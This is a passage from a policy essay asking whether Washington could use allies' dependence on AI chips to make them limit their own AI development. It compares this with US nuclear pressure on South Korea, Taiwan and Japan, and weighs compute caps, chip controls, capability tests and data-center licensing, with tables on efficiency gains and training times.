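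A refusal would be more telling if Taiwan could easily do what Washington asked. For example, Washington could make an arms sale depend on TSMC dropping a particular Chinese customer, a demand Taipei could meet within days. If Taipei refused and Washington delivered the weapons anyway because it feared for its chip supply, the American need for chips would have outweighed Taiwan's need for protection. A demand to make 1.4-nanometer chips in Arizona as soon as the plant was ready would be a similar test if Washington backed it with a threat to Taiwan's defense. Taipei has not yet refused either kind of demand.

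## A bomb and a level of capability: what is demanded and how compliance is judged

If Washington told Taipei to make TSMC drop a Chinese customer, both governments would soon know whether Taiwan had complied, because the target is binary. Governments would have much more to argue about if the demand were to keep AI below some level of capability, because that is a graded target, meaning a level on a scale.

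The nuclear demands that worked were mostly binary. Seoul had to cancel a contract, and Taipei had to shut down a reactor. Reagan's 5 percent limit on Pakistan's uranium enrichment was graded. Washington overlooked the breach mainly because it needed Pakistan, but the graded limit also made the breach easier to overlook.

### Why a clear line helps

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies can settle on a limit without negotiating if it stands out from the alternatives. He gave the example of poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could recognize a rule as simple as "no gas", while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he described a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper,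 and no single step seems worth a punishment.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem for a protector. Suppose that punishing an ally would do 5 points of harm to American interests through lost trade and goodwill. An ally's first bomb would do 20 points of harm, so Washington would punish the ally. Now suppose the limit is 100 units of computing power, and each extra unit does 0.5 points of harm. An ally that goes to 105 units does only 2.5 points of harm, so Washington lets it pass. If 105 then becomes the accepted level, the ally can go to 110 for the same reason.

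A clear line also makes the assurance more believable. An ally that has canceled a contract can prove it, and Washington would look dishonest if it punished the ally anyway. If the limit is vague, Washington can always find a violation, so an ally is more likely to be punished despite complying.

Even a ban on bombs needs a definition, as the United States found when it argued with Israel over what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. A government can also do a great deal of preparation without breaking the ban.

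### Japan and the Tokai plant

Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1976. Lanoszka finds that it did so mainly for domestic reasons and under little pressure from Washington. By then Japan was developing a prototype reprocessing plant at Tokai with French technology. The United States supplied about 90 percent of Japan's imported uranium and enrichment services, and a 1972 agreement gave it a legal right to intervene in the reprocessing program. In principle, the United States had as much leverage over Japan as it had held over South Korea.

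President Jimmy Carter wanted to stop the plant from starting. The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013) reports that in February 1977 an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat that, contrary to common belief, plutonium from ordinary power reactors could be used in weapons. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the dispute "a life or death issue" because Japan wanted to depend less on imported oil and uranium. Japan also objected that members of the European Community faced no similar American veto.

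The new American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, took Japan's side. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, told the secretary of state that Mansfield considered the Tokai reprocessing plant the most critical issue between the two countries. *U.S. withdrew opposition to Tokai plant* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports that Mansfield warned Carter that halting the plant would damage relations, and that Carter gave way. In September the two governments agreed that Tokai could run for a two-year trial, while Japan postponed its program for breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they use. President Ronald Reagan relaxed American control over the plant in October 1981, according to the National Security Archive's *US-Japan Negotiations Over Reprocessing, Plutonium Use* (2019).

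Lanoszka concludes that Washington had technological leverage over Japan and chose not to use it. The Soviet Union was building up its forces in the region, and Carter did not want to put the alliance at risk. Japan's plant was also nearly ready to operate, while South Korea had only a contract.

Lanoszka regards Japan's policy as nuclear hedging. He points to secret government studies of a Japanese deterrent and to politicians who doubted American protection. But he also cites a major study that found no evidence that Japan developed its plutonium programs to make building a bomb easier. Japan had good civilian reasons for the plant, which would also have served a weapons program.

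Japan held about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tons in Japan and the rest abroad, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. By that measure, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs and the whole stock for about 5,500.

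These figures are weak evidence of intentions. The stock inside Japan grew by 1.3 tons during 2025, but the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum attributes the rise to fuel that arrived from France for two reactors at the Takahama power station. There is no set tonnage at which a civilian stock becomes a threat.

So Japan has met the binary target of having no bomb while staying close to one for decades. Developing a bomb is a gradual process, and Washington set different limits for different allies. It would not accept reprocessing plants in South Korea or Taiwan, but for Japan it ruled out only the weapon. A clear limit on AI would also have to be a political choice about where to stop a gradual process.

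### Three ways to limit AI

The most common proposal is to limit training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a calculation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them capped the compute a developer could use to train one model, and the loosest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, was a thousand times higher than the strictest, 10²⁴. Schelling's "no gas" stood out because there was nothing between none and some, but no number in this range stands out in that way.

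A training cap also doesn't cover what developers do after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can improve a system's outputs by using more compute when it runs. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and researchers typically count only the compute used to train the small one.

Chip performance is easier to check, because an official can look up a chip's specifications, and American export controls already use it. But it doesn't show how many chips a buyer has or what the buyer uses them for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such controls assume governments can verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect smuggling through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent chips or combining many weaker ones. The controls don't give governments any of these abilities.

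Limits on tested capability address the danger most directly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligent" AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines such AI partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Officials would have to decide how broad the range must be and which humans to compare the system with.

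Testing also has to wait until a system is built, and by then it may already be dangerous. The results can be disputed too. In June 2026, Commerce Department officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger Fable 5's ability to find software flaws posed, even though they could examine the same model.

### What a fixed cap allows after two years

A cap on training compute weakens as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50.

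Suppose an ally accepts a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and never exceeds it. By Epoch AI's best guess, a model trained at the cap two years later would be as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 times as much compute, when the cap was set.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Original compute that a run at the cap matches after two years | Cap that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
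| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| 50 times | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. The ally would therefore gain nearly three years' growth in compute without breaking its promise, though that would not make its models a hundred times more capable.

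The true figure could be much lower. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and some gains may appear only when developers also use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that improvements in model design helped large training runs far more than small ones. Epoch AI calculates from these results a gain of 2.23 times a year for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, which would make the two-year total about 5 instead of 100. Even then, the cap would have to fall by four-fifths to hold capability constant.

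Whether this matters depends on what Washington wants. If it only wants to stay ahead of the ally, a fixed cap works, because American developers would get the same efficiency gains and could also use more compute. If it wants to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, it has to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction is a new demand that the ally can resist.

### Proposals to enforce limits through chips

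The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and might face sanctions.

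An ally that joined would have to find its existing chips and put any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The ally would also have to restrict some AI research because, as Scher and colleagues recognize, better algorithms would otherwise defeat the cap. The council in charge would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto, so Germany or Japan would have no vote on changes to the limits on its own companies and laboratories.

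Chinese participation would greatly increase American leverage, since an ally that lost access to Nvidia's chips could not turn to Huawei. Coe and Vaynman made a similar argument about the superpowers and nuclear weapons. But Washington would also need help from the allies it was restraining. The plan requires inspectors to follow new chips from factory to data center, and most of the factories and many of the essential machines are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

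Other proposals rely on shared export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) would sort buyers into classes that determine who can receive chips and how many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a system in which an international authority licenses exports to listed countries and owners register where their chips are. Scher and Thiergart warn that such a system would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it.

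The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill Sanders introduced in March 2026, would apply the same idea directly to allies. It would halt new AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs, electricity prices and other matters. It would also ban exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without "comparable" laws, with no exception for allies. Japan or Britain would have to review AI products before release and protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, among other things, or lose its supply of these chips. The bill resembles the nuclear sanctions laws of the 1970s, but the Commerce Department would have to judge whether another country's labor and environmental rules were comparable to American ones. When Sanders introduced the bill, it was unlikely to pass either chamber, according to WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill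 to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

### Has Washington asked an ally to restrain its own AI?

Washington is not publicly known to have used an ally's dependence on chips to make that ally limit its own AI development, though it may have done so privately. The controls Japan and the Netherlands adopted on chipmaking machines were meant to restrain China. The conditions in the Gulf deals mainly concerned Chinese equipment, diversion of chips and investment in the United States.

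The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad follows the same pattern. Even its license requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries respond to the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Washington lets a Thai company have the chips, the company can train a model of any capability.

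The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule came closest to limiting partners themselves, since it would have capped chip purchases even by Poland, a NATO ally. But it rationed supply and did not call for any government to stop the training of a particular model.

President Donald Trump has used the threat of a chip cutoff to push allies toward looser rules. In August 2025 he threatened countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*). Unless they removed those measures, he wrote, he would raise tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*). In May, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) promoted a bill that would speed up AI exports to allies while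 keeping "strategic leverage" over the technology permanently in American hands.

The nuclear record offers only indirect evidence about AI restraint. South Korea gave up a plant that Washington did not want any ally in South Korea's position to have, whereas Washington has so far wanted its allies to buy more AI technology.

### A line at the large data center

Supporters of AI limits can reply that a government could judge compliance without measuring capability. It could demand that an ally build no large data center without a license, much as Washington demanded that South Korea build no reprocessing plant. Any large data center built without a license would be a breach, whatever model the ally trained there.

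Large data centers are easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one researcher's method for spotting them in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough power for 10,000 H100s. Such sites need conspicuous cooling equipment. The largest take about two years to build, so other governments would have time to react. Sanders's moratorium bill sets a similar threshold of 20 megawatts, combined with signs of AI use such as liquid cooling.

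Smaller sites are much harder to find. The same method missed every site below 10 megawatts in the sample. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a government trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Hiding a site would be harder for an open society that buys its chips from Nvidia than for China, because sales records, planning permits and journalists could all expose it.

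Whether a 20-megawatt threshold is low enough depends on the cap it is meant to enforce. The following times assume that H100s run at half their advertised speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

| Unlicensed site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 64 years |
| 20,000 H100s, or about 20 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 years |

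The data center line would work fairly well for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, since a site just below the line would need three years to reach the cap, but it would be almost useless for a cap of 10²⁴. It would also become less effective as training became more efficient. After a hundredfold gain, a site with 20,000 H100s could take just 12 days to train a model that originally needed 10²⁷ FLOP. Washington would then have to demand licenses for smaller sites, which are more numerous and harder to find.

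A license would also not show what a data center is being used for. From above, a site that answers customers' questions looks the same as one that trains a new model, so inspectors would have to check its work. An ally with licensed data centers would be much like Japan with its plutonium, complying with the rules but able to break them quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this objection to letting countries keep their chips. They write that if the chips and factories were destroyed, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but that this would also end the uses of AI they want to preserve.
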